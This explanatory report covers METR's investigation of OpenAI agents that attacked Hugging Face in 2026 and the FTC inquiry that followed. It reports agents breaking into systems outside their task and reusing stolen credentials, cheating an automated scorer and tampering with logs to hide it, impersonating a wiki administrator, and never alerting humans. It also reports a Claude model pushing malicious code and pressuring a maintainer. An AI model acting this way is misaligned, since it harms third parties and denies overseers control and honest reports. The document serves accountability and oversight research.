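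The agents also cooperated more than their individual tasks required. One coordinator sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group information, occasionally after agents acting as recruiters pressured them. METR thought the group had reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. However, METR never saw the group find a general way to fool the scorer.

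Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The same agent had originally found the Hugging Face credentials. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried.

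### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model had first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. METR could not investigate either of these. It also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected system and, by its own account, erased the earlier messages.

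Within those dates, METR could answer seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The scope excluded several questions that METR had raised publicly in July, including whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat.

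METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The noted redactions include details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. METR also corrected the draft and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The opening statement covers only redactions, so readers cannot judge how much those other edits mattered.

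METR could include at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, so it had to paraphrase some of the others, and it marked where it had done so. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI's report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

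METR took no fee and did not profit from the roughly $400,000 in free credits, which covered the cost of running OpenAI's model over OpenAI's records. But it could hardly have done the analysis without the credits. METR also admitted that its relations with companies had influenced the drafting. This is more of a concern, because the admission is too general for readers to tell which passages were affected.

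### Critics of the arrangement

In one of the sharpest criticisms, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong post that announced the report, argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove what it disliked and could decline to invite METR back. In the commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested a law to compel companies if they would not agree. The commenter praised the investigators' work and criticized only OpenAI.

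Other commenters objected to the small team, the narrow date range and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to examine its own conduct. One argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly when it learned that the agents' coordination had begun outside the period it could properly examine. Someone who appeared to be one of the investigators replied that root causes were out of scope. The critic answered that the missing evidence was more immediate, namely what the agents were reading when they began to coordinate. Another commenter defended OpenAI, noting that it had twice let the investigators return for more data.

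METR's published findings are embarrassing enough to OpenAI that the company probably didn't dictate them. The objection about scope is harder to answer, because however candidly METR answered its seven questions, readers cannot know what it would have found by asking different ones.

Some critics thought the problem went beyond this one agreement. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she said that nuclear power and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders can get access to their systems. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI cited METR's report when they called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies.

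### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had asked for much more than it got. It published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI and two months before its Senate testimony on agent incidents. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

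Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what had happened, much as METR did in August. They would then look for the cause. They might ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with it. This part requires access to the models and their training data as well as to records of the incident. The August investigation fell well short of that:

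| Access in METR's proposal | Access in the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | None, as training was out of scope |
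| For deeper study, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Within seven weeks of the attack, the August report provided such facts and corrected the early account of the agents' motive. Finding the cause would probably require access to the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not access it.

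## The FTC investigation from summer to December 2026

METR's president, Chris Painter, was due to describe the Hugging Face attack to a Senate subcommittee on the afternoon of 30 September. That morning the New York Post reported that the FTC was investigating the leading AI companies, and just after 11 a.m. CBS News published the agency's confirmation. At least nine news organisations ran the story that day. They relied on an FTC spokesperson, who confirmed very little, and on anonymous sources, who told them more.

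### What the FTC confirmed

The Post's reporters, Marisa Schultz and Josh Christenson, cited administration officials. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), they reported that the FTC was drafting civil investigative demands and expected to send them in the coming weeks. A "senior FTC official" told them that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started the investigation himself.

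The spokesperson confirmed the investigation to CBS News, CNBC, the Associated Press and Axios. It covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies and concerned risks to consumers. According to Constantin, the spokesperson told CBS that the FTC had opened the investigation in the summer and was examining whether the companies had broken the FTC Act. The spokesperson declined to name the other companies when CNBC asked. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the spokesperson declined to comment further.

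Other outlets relied on people who are harder to identify. ABC News' one-sentence *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites "a source familiar with the investigations". Capelouto and Gold, writing for Semafor, cite an FTC official. According to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), the Washington Post spoke to a senior agency official who wanted anonymity because the investigation was not yet public. Some of these sources may be the same person, possibly the one who had spoken to the New York Post, so there may be fewer independent sources than outlets.

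*FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a New York Times source's account that the FTC planned to review whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The agency would "probably" also look at whether rogue agents had harmed consumers. In September, the source was apparently unsure whether the investigation covered incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

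None of these accounts quotes a named FTC official about the investigation. Several include remarks by Ferguson, but he made them at an event the week before, while discussing proposals for new AI laws.

### How METR came into the story

The spokesperson's confirmation did not obviously include METR. The FTC spoke of "other AI companies", and few people would use that phrase for a nonprofit that tests other organisations' models. METR's name reached the public through the press, in accounts that differ on what METR is and on what the FTC wanted with it:

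| Account | Description of METR | What the FTC would do |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, as relayed by Constantin | One of the companies | Request information from it |
| Constantin, summary under the headline | One of the AI labs | Include it in the investigation |
| Constantin, main text | A nonprofit AI research group | Request information from it |
| Capelouto and Gold | "A prominent safety watchdog" | Investigate it |
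| Deutscher | "A nonprofit AI safety lab" | "Scrutinize" it |

The Associated Press, ABC and Axios stories of that day did not mention METR at all.

"Research group" is the most accurate of these descriptions. "Company" and "lab" are misleading here because reporters use both words for the businesses that build AI models, so a reader could easily mistake METR for another developer under suspicion.

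The last column matters more because it bears on whether METR is only a recipient or also a target. Capelouto and Gold wrote that the FTC was investigating AI labs and a watchdog "over the potential dangers of their technology". Taken literally, that makes METR a target. But they cite their FTC official only for confirming the investigation, and METR has no consumer technology that could be dangerous in this way. Constantin's article gives the stronger version in its summary and the weaker one, attributed to CBS, in its text.

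The weaker version is better supported, because its origin is clearer and it fits what an Axios source said two weeks later about demands to "third party" organisations. It is still unclear from the available accounts whether the FTC's spokesperson named METR to CBS or CBS learned the name some other way. The spokesperson's refusal to name further companies to CNBC suggests the latter, though METR may not have counted as a company.

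Of these reporters, only Deutscher suggested a connection between METR and the subject of the investigation. She noted that METR had helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face and that Anthropic had more recently "hired" it to review security incidents involving Anthropic's agents. "Hired" is probably the wrong word, since METR's policy is to refuse payment for assessments.

### When the investigation began

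The accounts also disagree about the start date:

| Account | Who said it | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "This summer" | FTC spokesperson, to CBS News | June to September 2026 |
| "A few weeks ago" | Senior FTC official, to the New York Post | Late August or September, in ordinary usage |
| Before the Hugging Face incident | The same official | Before 11 July, when the main attack began |
| Under way for months | The New York Post, as relayed by the Associated Press | July or earlier |
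| "Earlier this year" | Capelouto and Gold | Any time in 2026 |

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, wrote that the investigation had been going on "for weeks" and had begun before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack. If the official meant the attack itself, Walker's account allows a start up to ten days later than the official's.

A start in June or the first days of July would fit nearly all of these, since it would be in the summer, before the attack and months before the end of September. It would not fit "a few weeks ago", because an investigation that began before 11 July was more than eleven weeks old by then. The official who used that phrase also placed the start before the attack, so the inconsistency can't be explained by two sources having different information.

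The official may have been speaking loosely, or the two remarks may describe different steps, such as an early staff inquiry and a later decision by Ferguson to expand it or to use compulsory demands. Such a sequence would be normal for an agency investigation, but nobody at the FTC is reported to have described it that way.

According to Constantin, Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had already probed Hugging Face in May. If the official meant that the investigation predated those first probes, it would have begun in the spring, and the spokesperson's "this summer" would be wrong. The official more likely meant the July events, which were what the public then knew as the Hugging Face incident.

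If the investigation did begin that early, METR's August 2026 report cannot have caused it, although the report could have influenced whom the FTC later chose to question.

### The White House accord

The day before the story broke, President Donald Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. Constantin names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among the signatories. Trump compared the document to a constitution, but Walker found its rules similar to what the companies were already doing. "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said afterwards, according to Raw Story.

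The FTC's investigation became public the next morning. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue agents. The FTC had apparently been at work since the summer, so it was not reacting to the accord. The investigation also contradicted the accord less than it seemed to. Later on the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance said that companies had to build products that were safe for consumers, and he suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could still enforce existing law if they fell short.

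Ferguson had made a compatible argument at a Reuters event the week before, warning that established companies could use new regulation to build "a wall and a moat" around their technology. He also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding regulation. Amodei had called that month for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. An investigation under the FTC Act let the administration act on such dangers without conceding that it needed a new law. Raw Story similarly described the investigation as a useful talking point for the administration.

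The companies were already under pressure from several directions that week:

- On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed.
- On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. The same day Florida's attorney general cited the Axios report in asking a court for a temporary injunction against the company.
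- On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. It asked for an order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computer systems, and did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The last two were attempts to do through the courts what the FTC might do through enforcement. The California suit called OpenAI's conduct an "unfair business practice", which is close to the wording of the FTC Act.

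### Painter's testimony

The hearing began about three and a half hours after CBS published the FTC's confirmation. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists it for 2:30 p.m. before the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and names Painter first among the witnesses. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation, which left METR to explain the incident in public. METR had seen OpenAI's records under an agreement with the company.

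METR published the written testimony as Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. It covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns in agents' behaviour across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. Painter began by telling the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems doing.

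Most of the figures Painter gave at the hearing came from METR's August report, but one differed. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while METR had reported tens of thousands. Painter may have misspoken, or the article may have misreported him.

Painter told the senators that the attack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". He said the agents had found ways to cheat on their test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. This is a fair summary of the August findings, but a listener could easily have thought the agents were hiding the cheating from people rather than from an automated scorer.

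METR had already made its position on preventing future incidents public in July, when it proposed independent root-cause investigations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs another evaluator, Apollo Research, made related recommendations at the hearing. He called for stronger monitoring and independent evaluations throughout a model's development, and said developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in ways that people could not fully understand.

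Senators focused more on liability. Hawley wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported that the discussion also covered how to harden the government's own computer systems. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that nobody in government knew how many incidents there had been, because companies might never report many of them.

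Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the testimony closest to the FTC's investigation. He said that existing law offered some ways to hold companies responsible, including federal and state rules against unfair or deceptive practices, the rules the FTC was reported to be applying. But he expected years of confusing court decisions unless Congress passed new legislation, which he asked it to do. Criminal law often requires proof that someone intended the harm, which is difficult to establish when an autonomous agent caused it. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which would hold a company responsible even if it had been careful, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

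### The October demands

The FTC sent its first demands on Wednesday 14 October, two weeks after it confirmed the investigation. Curi (2026) reported them the next morning in *Scoop* for Axios, citing one person familiar with the matter. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations but again declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Everything else reported about the contents of the demands comes from Curi's source.

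Each demand was more than 50 pages long, at least three times the length of the one Media Matters fought in 2025. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about privacy policies, security incidents and safeguards. The Times's September report had left it unclear whether the investigation would cover agents' behaviour, but the requests about security incidents and safeguards show that it does.

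These requests fit the two parts of the law. Marketing and privacy documents contain the promises the FTC would need for a deception case, and records of incidents and safeguards are an obvious place to look for the harm that makes a practice unfair.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in late September shows why the FTC might want both kinds of document. Rogue agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times, according to Deutscher. They took the images from a training dataset that included prompts from the consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI has a setting that lets users keep their conversations out of training. Its privacy documents would show what it had told users about their images, and its incident records would show whether it had done what it said. Whether a company kept its privacy promises is a much more ordinary consumer protection question than whether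 an agent might escape its developer's control.

Deutscher suggested that the FTC might also be interested in how OpenAI handles health data, since the company had launched features in July that answer questions about users' medical records. No official is reported to have confirmed such an interest.

OpenAI responded that safety was a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the initial reports included no statement from Anthropic.

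On the day the FTC sent the demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. By then Ferguson was also co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new body set up by Trump. A week earlier, after what Curi describes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, the force had told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. Within about two weeks of the voluntary accord of 29 September, the administration had therefore added an instruction to report incidents and compulsory demands about past ones.

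### Executives' testimony and the position of METR

Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products and would send demands to "third party AI organizations at a later date".

In late October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and could lead to changes in how it designs its models. The second warning is realistic because the FTC often settles cases on condition that a company changes its practices, as it did with the advertising groups. The warning does not mean that Anthropic expected the FTC to find a violation.

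The phrase "third party AI organizations" in the second step fits METR, and CBS had already reported that the FTC planned to ask METR for information. But the phrase also fits Apollo Research, Irregular and other outside testers, and Curi's source did not name any of them. The wording suggests that the FTC thought these organisations held evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, at least when it was planning the demands.

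By early December 2026, no report that METR had received a demand appears to have become public, nor does any statement by METR about the investigation. A demand could still have gone unreported, because the FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential and confirmed the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic only after Axios had revealed them. Recipients have no duty to announce a demand, and one that cooperates or negotiates quietly with FTC staff may never appear in the public record. A petition to quash would have made the demand public. METR may therefore be answering a demand, or the FTC may have delayed sending one or decided not to.

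## Possible reasons for including METR

No official has publicly explained why the FTC wanted information from METR, but METR's name probably came from the agency rather than from a journalist's guess. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters on 30 September that the FTC would send formal demands to "top AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR" and would make their executives testify. The wording may be the reporters' own, but they attribute the plan to the official.

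At least five explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. The best evidence would be the text of a demand to METR, because a CID must describe the suspected conduct and its questions would show what the FTC wanted to know. Without that text, the main evidence is the order of events, the public remarks of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and the FTC's past treatment of similar organisations.

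### What the dates rule out

If the investigation started before July, METR's August report could not have caused it, but Reuters is more cautious about the sequence. The official it cited said only that Ferguson had "concerns" about the companies before the attack, and that the attack made the matter more urgent. Ferguson could have had concerns for months before opening an investigation, so by this account it could also have started in late July or August.

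The FTC could have decided to question METR at any point up to 30 September, and by then it could have read both of METR's reports on agents.

Two events in September also came too late to start the investigation, which the FTC had opened in the summer, but either could have influenced whom it chose to question. In the second week of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and on 14 September a broad accusation against METR appeared on X.

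### METR as a witness

The simplest explanation is that METR has evidence about the two companies. Both have used METR to investigate security incidents involving their agents, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The Hill's Deutscher also highlighted this work. Neither article reports an official giving this as the reason, but it is the only one of the five explanations that reporters have mentioned alongside news of the investigation.

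METR's records would let the FTC check the answers it gets from OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold the original records and received direct demands for them in October. Suppose OpenAI told METR in August that it had discovered the attack on one date, and later gave the FTC a different date. The FTC would notice only if it had both accounts. METR's investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers within weeks of the attack, before the researchers had reason to prepare for questions from a federal agency. OpenAI may have no equivalent of any notes the investigators kept.

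METR's private reports could also show what a company knew about its own weaknesses. The FTC has previously acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, according to the Milwaukee Sun. In such cases, it helps to show that the company could have foreseen the problem and fixed it at a reasonable cost. If METR warned a company of a specific gap in monitoring in one of its private reports from the spring, and the company left the gap open until agents exploited it, the FTC would have a much stronger case. There is no public evidence of such a warning.

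The FTC has questioned outside assessors before. In March 2016 it ordered nine firms, including PricewaterhouseCoopers and Mandiant, to explain how they checked whether businesses met the payment card industry's security standard. It asked for sample assessments and how the firms dealt with their clients, but did not accuse any firm of breaking the law. Those were Section 6(b) orders, which the FTC probably cannot send to a nonprofit like METR, but it could ask many of the same questions in a CID.

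If the FTC sees METR mainly as a witness, it would ask for METR's agreements with the two companies, its private reports, unredacted drafts, and correspondence about what to redact. Most questions would refer to particular models or incidents. The FTC would have little reason to ask about METR's donors, except perhaps to judge how reliable METR's evidence was. The plan to make executives testify is also consistent with this view, since someone would have to explain how METR gathered and selected its material.

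The order of the demands also supports this explanation. Curi's source said the FTC would approach third-party organisations after the AI companies. Investigators often work in that order because they can see from the first set of documents which gaps an outsider might fill.

METR may be a less useful witness than it seems. Its researchers read OpenAI's transcripts on OpenAI's premises and may have kept few of them. The FTC could also obtain METR's private reports from the companies that received them, which might explain why no demand to METR had become public by December.

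### A loose grouping with the AI labs

METR may have been included in the story because somebody used a careless label. The Reuters sentence describes METR as both a research group and a top AI developer, and the second description is wrong. Other early accounts also blurred the distinction between research groups and developers, including Capelouto and Gold's article for Semafor, which had METR in its headline. Ruberry's Semafor article, published about three and a half hours later, had only OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline.

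On this view, the FTC never gave much thought to including METR in the investigation. It would probably send METR either nothing or a lightly edited copy of the demand to the AI companies. A copy would be easy to recognise because it would ask for advertisements and consumer product privacy policies, though METR has no consumer products.

The confirmed October demands went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. That is consistent with this explanation but also with the others, since the FTC had reportedly always planned to approach third parties later.

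The explanation also doesn't easily account for METR being named. An official listing AI developers from memory would surely think of Google, Meta and xAI before a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, so somebody at the FTC more likely had METR specifically in mind. The official may have listed several organisations that were due to receive demands, and a reporter on deadline may have described them all as developers. Loose grouping would then explain the misleading descriptions of METR, but the FTC would still have had some other reason for wanting its information.

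Semafor's second headline is weak evidence of a correction, because OpenAI and Anthropic are much better known than METR and an editor short of space would keep their names.

### METR's own claims

The FTC could be interested in what METR says about itself, or in what the companies say about METR's reviews. The agency has brought cases over claims made by organisations that vouch for others. The best known involves TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals that businesses could display on their websites to show that TRUSTe had checked how they handled personal information.

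The FTC announced its settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014, after alleging two kinds of deception:

- TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every business each year. According to the FTC, it skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.
- TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, but it went on recertifying businesses whose privacy policies still called it a nonprofit. The FTC alleged that this gave those businesses the means to deceive their customers.

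TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process and corporate status. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the allegation about corporate status, because TRUSTe had not misrepresented its status to the businesses it certified. The FTC did not have to show that any certified website had misused personal data, because visitors who saw the seal were relying on a yearly check that TRUSTe had not always done.

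A comparable case against METR would need a specific false claim by METR about its methods or independence. For example, METR might say that it gave an agent six attempts at every task when it gave only two, or that it took no money from AI companies when it did. There is no public evidence of either. METR has also been unusually willing to publish the limits of its work, including OpenAI's control over the August investigation, which would make it harder to argue that it misled people about those limits.

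The strongest public accusation came from Kevin Bass, who alleged in a post on X on 14 September that METR could not judge Anthropic fairly because METR's funders depended on Anthropic's success (Bass 2026). He attributed this dependence to Anthropic stock that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put into the Good Ventures Foundation. He wrote that the stock was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

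That conclusion goes well beyond his argument. Bass describes an indirect link, from Anthropic's share price to a foundation, and from there to organisations that he says support METR. A payroll would mean Anthropic pays METR, which METR's policy forbids. His weaker point is still reasonable, since a donor with a large stake in one AI company has an interest in how evaluators judge it, even if the donor never mentions the subject. METR's conduct only weakly supports the suspicion that it favours Anthropic. Its most damaging report was about OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, but its May report also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

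If the FTC doubted METR's claims, it would ask for evidence behind particular statements on METR's website and in its reports. It would also ask about donors, free computing credits, staff with financial interests in AI companies, and cases in which a company had changed METR's conclusions. Questions about how METR words its public statements would be an especially strong sign of doubt, since the FTC would rarely ask them of a mere witness.

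TRUSTe is a poor comparison for METR in two other ways. It sold its seals and was a for-profit company by the time of the case, whereas METR is a donor-funded nonprofit that the FTC probably cannot sue under Section 5. TRUSTe's seal was also meant for ordinary shoppers, while METR's findings appear mostly in technical documents that few consumers read, so the FTC would struggle to show that a misleading phrase in one of them affected what anyone bought.

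The companies' claims about METR are a more plausible subject. If OpenAI or Anthropic used METR's name to reassure customers, the FTC could ask whether METR's findings supported the message. Under the FTC's endorsement guidelines, advertisers should also disclose connections that could affect an endorser's credibility, and free access to a company's models might count as one. The FTC would then suspect the company of deception, and METR would again be a witness. This is an inference, because the reported contents of the October demands include marketing materials but not METR or any other evaluator.

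### Harm from testing

Several of the year's incidents happened during tests of AI agents, so the FTC might want to know whether evaluators test safely. The week before the investigation became public, Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks that cause harm, according to Reuters. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, Bolt (2026) summarised his position as holding human operators accountable, not the tools.

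This is compatible with a position Ferguson took before he became chairman. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. He objected to treating the service as illegal just because somebody might commit fraud with it. In both cases he held the people who direct an AI system responsible. An evaluator that gives an agent a hacking task is directing it, so the principle could also apply to evaluators, though Ferguson mentioned only developers.

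The principle also has support in Techdirt, a site that is often hostile to Ferguson. Glyn Moody argued there on 9 September that calling software "rogue" is an unhelpful way of treating it as though it were human. One of his examples is a group of OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. On 26 May they began signing some edits with a name they had registered that was almost identical to an administrator's, but with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". Whoever ran the wiki had no part in OpenAI's work and no way to avoid the intrusion.

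Some of the 2026 cases have been traced to test environments run by an outside tester, the commercial evaluator Irregular. Outside testing can divide responsibility between the vendor and the developer. If a vendor builds a mock company for an agent to attack but leaves the environment connected to the internet, the agent may attack a real company instead. The vendor would have controlled the connection, while the developer would have supplied the model and perhaps turned off its safeguards. An investigator would need records from both to decide who had been careless.

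A tester with no commercial motive can also make such a mistake. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) that the model had internet access and was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

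METR's work carries some of the same risk. It runs agents on cybersecurity tasks, among others, and has tested at least one model with its usual restrictions apparently removed. But no public report appears to link METR's tests to an attack on an outsider. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the test and METR investigated afterwards. When METR's researcher attacked Anthropic's monitors, Anthropic had agreed to the exercise, and a person played the part of the AI. The FTC therefore has much more reason to question Irregular about unsafe testing, and Irregular is a for-profit company that the FTC could sue.

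The FTC would also face a legal difficulty in objecting to safety testing as such, because the test for unfairness takes account of a practice's benefits, and safety testing is partly meant to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it. The FTC would have a stronger case against a specific lapse, such as an unnecessary internet connection.

If the FTC suspected METR of a lapse, it would ask how METR isolates its agents, what instructions it gives them, when it lets them use the internet, and whether they have ever reached someone else's system. It would also want METR's incident logs and any warnings METR sent to the people affected. If the FTC saw METR as a witness instead, it would ask mainly about the companies' runs.

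### Suspicion of rules that favour large companies

The last explanation is that the FTC suspects AI safety groups of helping large companies get regulations that keep out smaller rivals. Ferguson has voiced this suspicion about the companies themselves. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he was asked, in effect, about Amodei's proposal of the previous week to let competing developers agree on a slower pace without breaking antitrust law. He said he was giving his personal opinion and, without naming Anthropic, replied, "They're asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

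Ferguson objected in particular to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, saying this made "all of my alarm bells go off" and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* interprets the remarks as casting doubt on the companies' sincerity about safety. According to the Milwaukee Sun, he gave his "wall and a moat" warning the following week at a Reuters event in Austin, where he also said the country should look to existing laws before passing new ones.

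A familiar economic argument is that a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If the law required a $5 million evaluation before each release, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on one evaluation, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The rule could therefore reduce competition even if all its supporters cared only about safety. An agreement to slow down raises a further concern because cartels also limit output, and they are easier to maintain if somebody can check that members are complying.

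METR could fit either role in that argument. Compulsory evaluations would increase demand for evaluators, and verifying an agreed slowdown would require someone with access to several rival laboratories. Bass made the first connection, claiming that Amodei had proposed METR as a third-party evaluator and that METR wanted to become a better-funded regulator of AI. The second connection is only an inference. Ferguson did not mention METR or any other evaluator in his reported remarks, and neither he nor any other official appears to have endorsed Bass's theory.

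Bass published his post the day before Ferguson appeared at Georgetown. Amodei's proposal was already in the news, which is enough to explain why both men were discussing the subject that week.

The FTC's record is a stronger reason to take this explanation seriously. Under Ferguson, it demanded documents from Media Matters and NewsGuard on the theory that their judgements had helped advertisers to organise a boycott. It could plausibly suspect that an evaluator's judgements were helping AI companies to coordinate. The agency has also not always backed down when a judge objected to its treatment of a nonprofit. According to a critical article in Techdirt, it sued the transgender health association WPATH in June, a month after a federal court had found its investigation of the group unconstitutional.

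But the AI investigation is reportedly about consumer protection, and barriers to entry would normally come under the separate rule against unfair methods of competition. The Supreme Court has also held, since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), that companies do not break antitrust law simply by campaigning for legislation that would hurt their competitors. METR and the laboratories could presumably campaign together for compulsory evaluations on the same basis. A private agreement among the laboratories to slow down would not have this protection unless Congress granted the exemption.

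METR's proposals also seem poorly suited to helping the largest companies. Most of the burden of its root-cause investigations would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and their biggest competitors, since they have the most capable agents and have disclosed the most serious incidents. The proposals could still favor these companies, though, because a rule that inconveniences a large company could ruin a small one.

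If this were the FTC's real interest, the agency would ask for METR's communications with lawmakers, its discussions with Anthropic about regulation, and anything it had written about a coordinated slowdown. Many of the questions would then be unrelated to incidents. The agency might also ask about other safety organisations, as it asked Media Matters for its communications with thirteen other groups.

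### Documents that could settle the question

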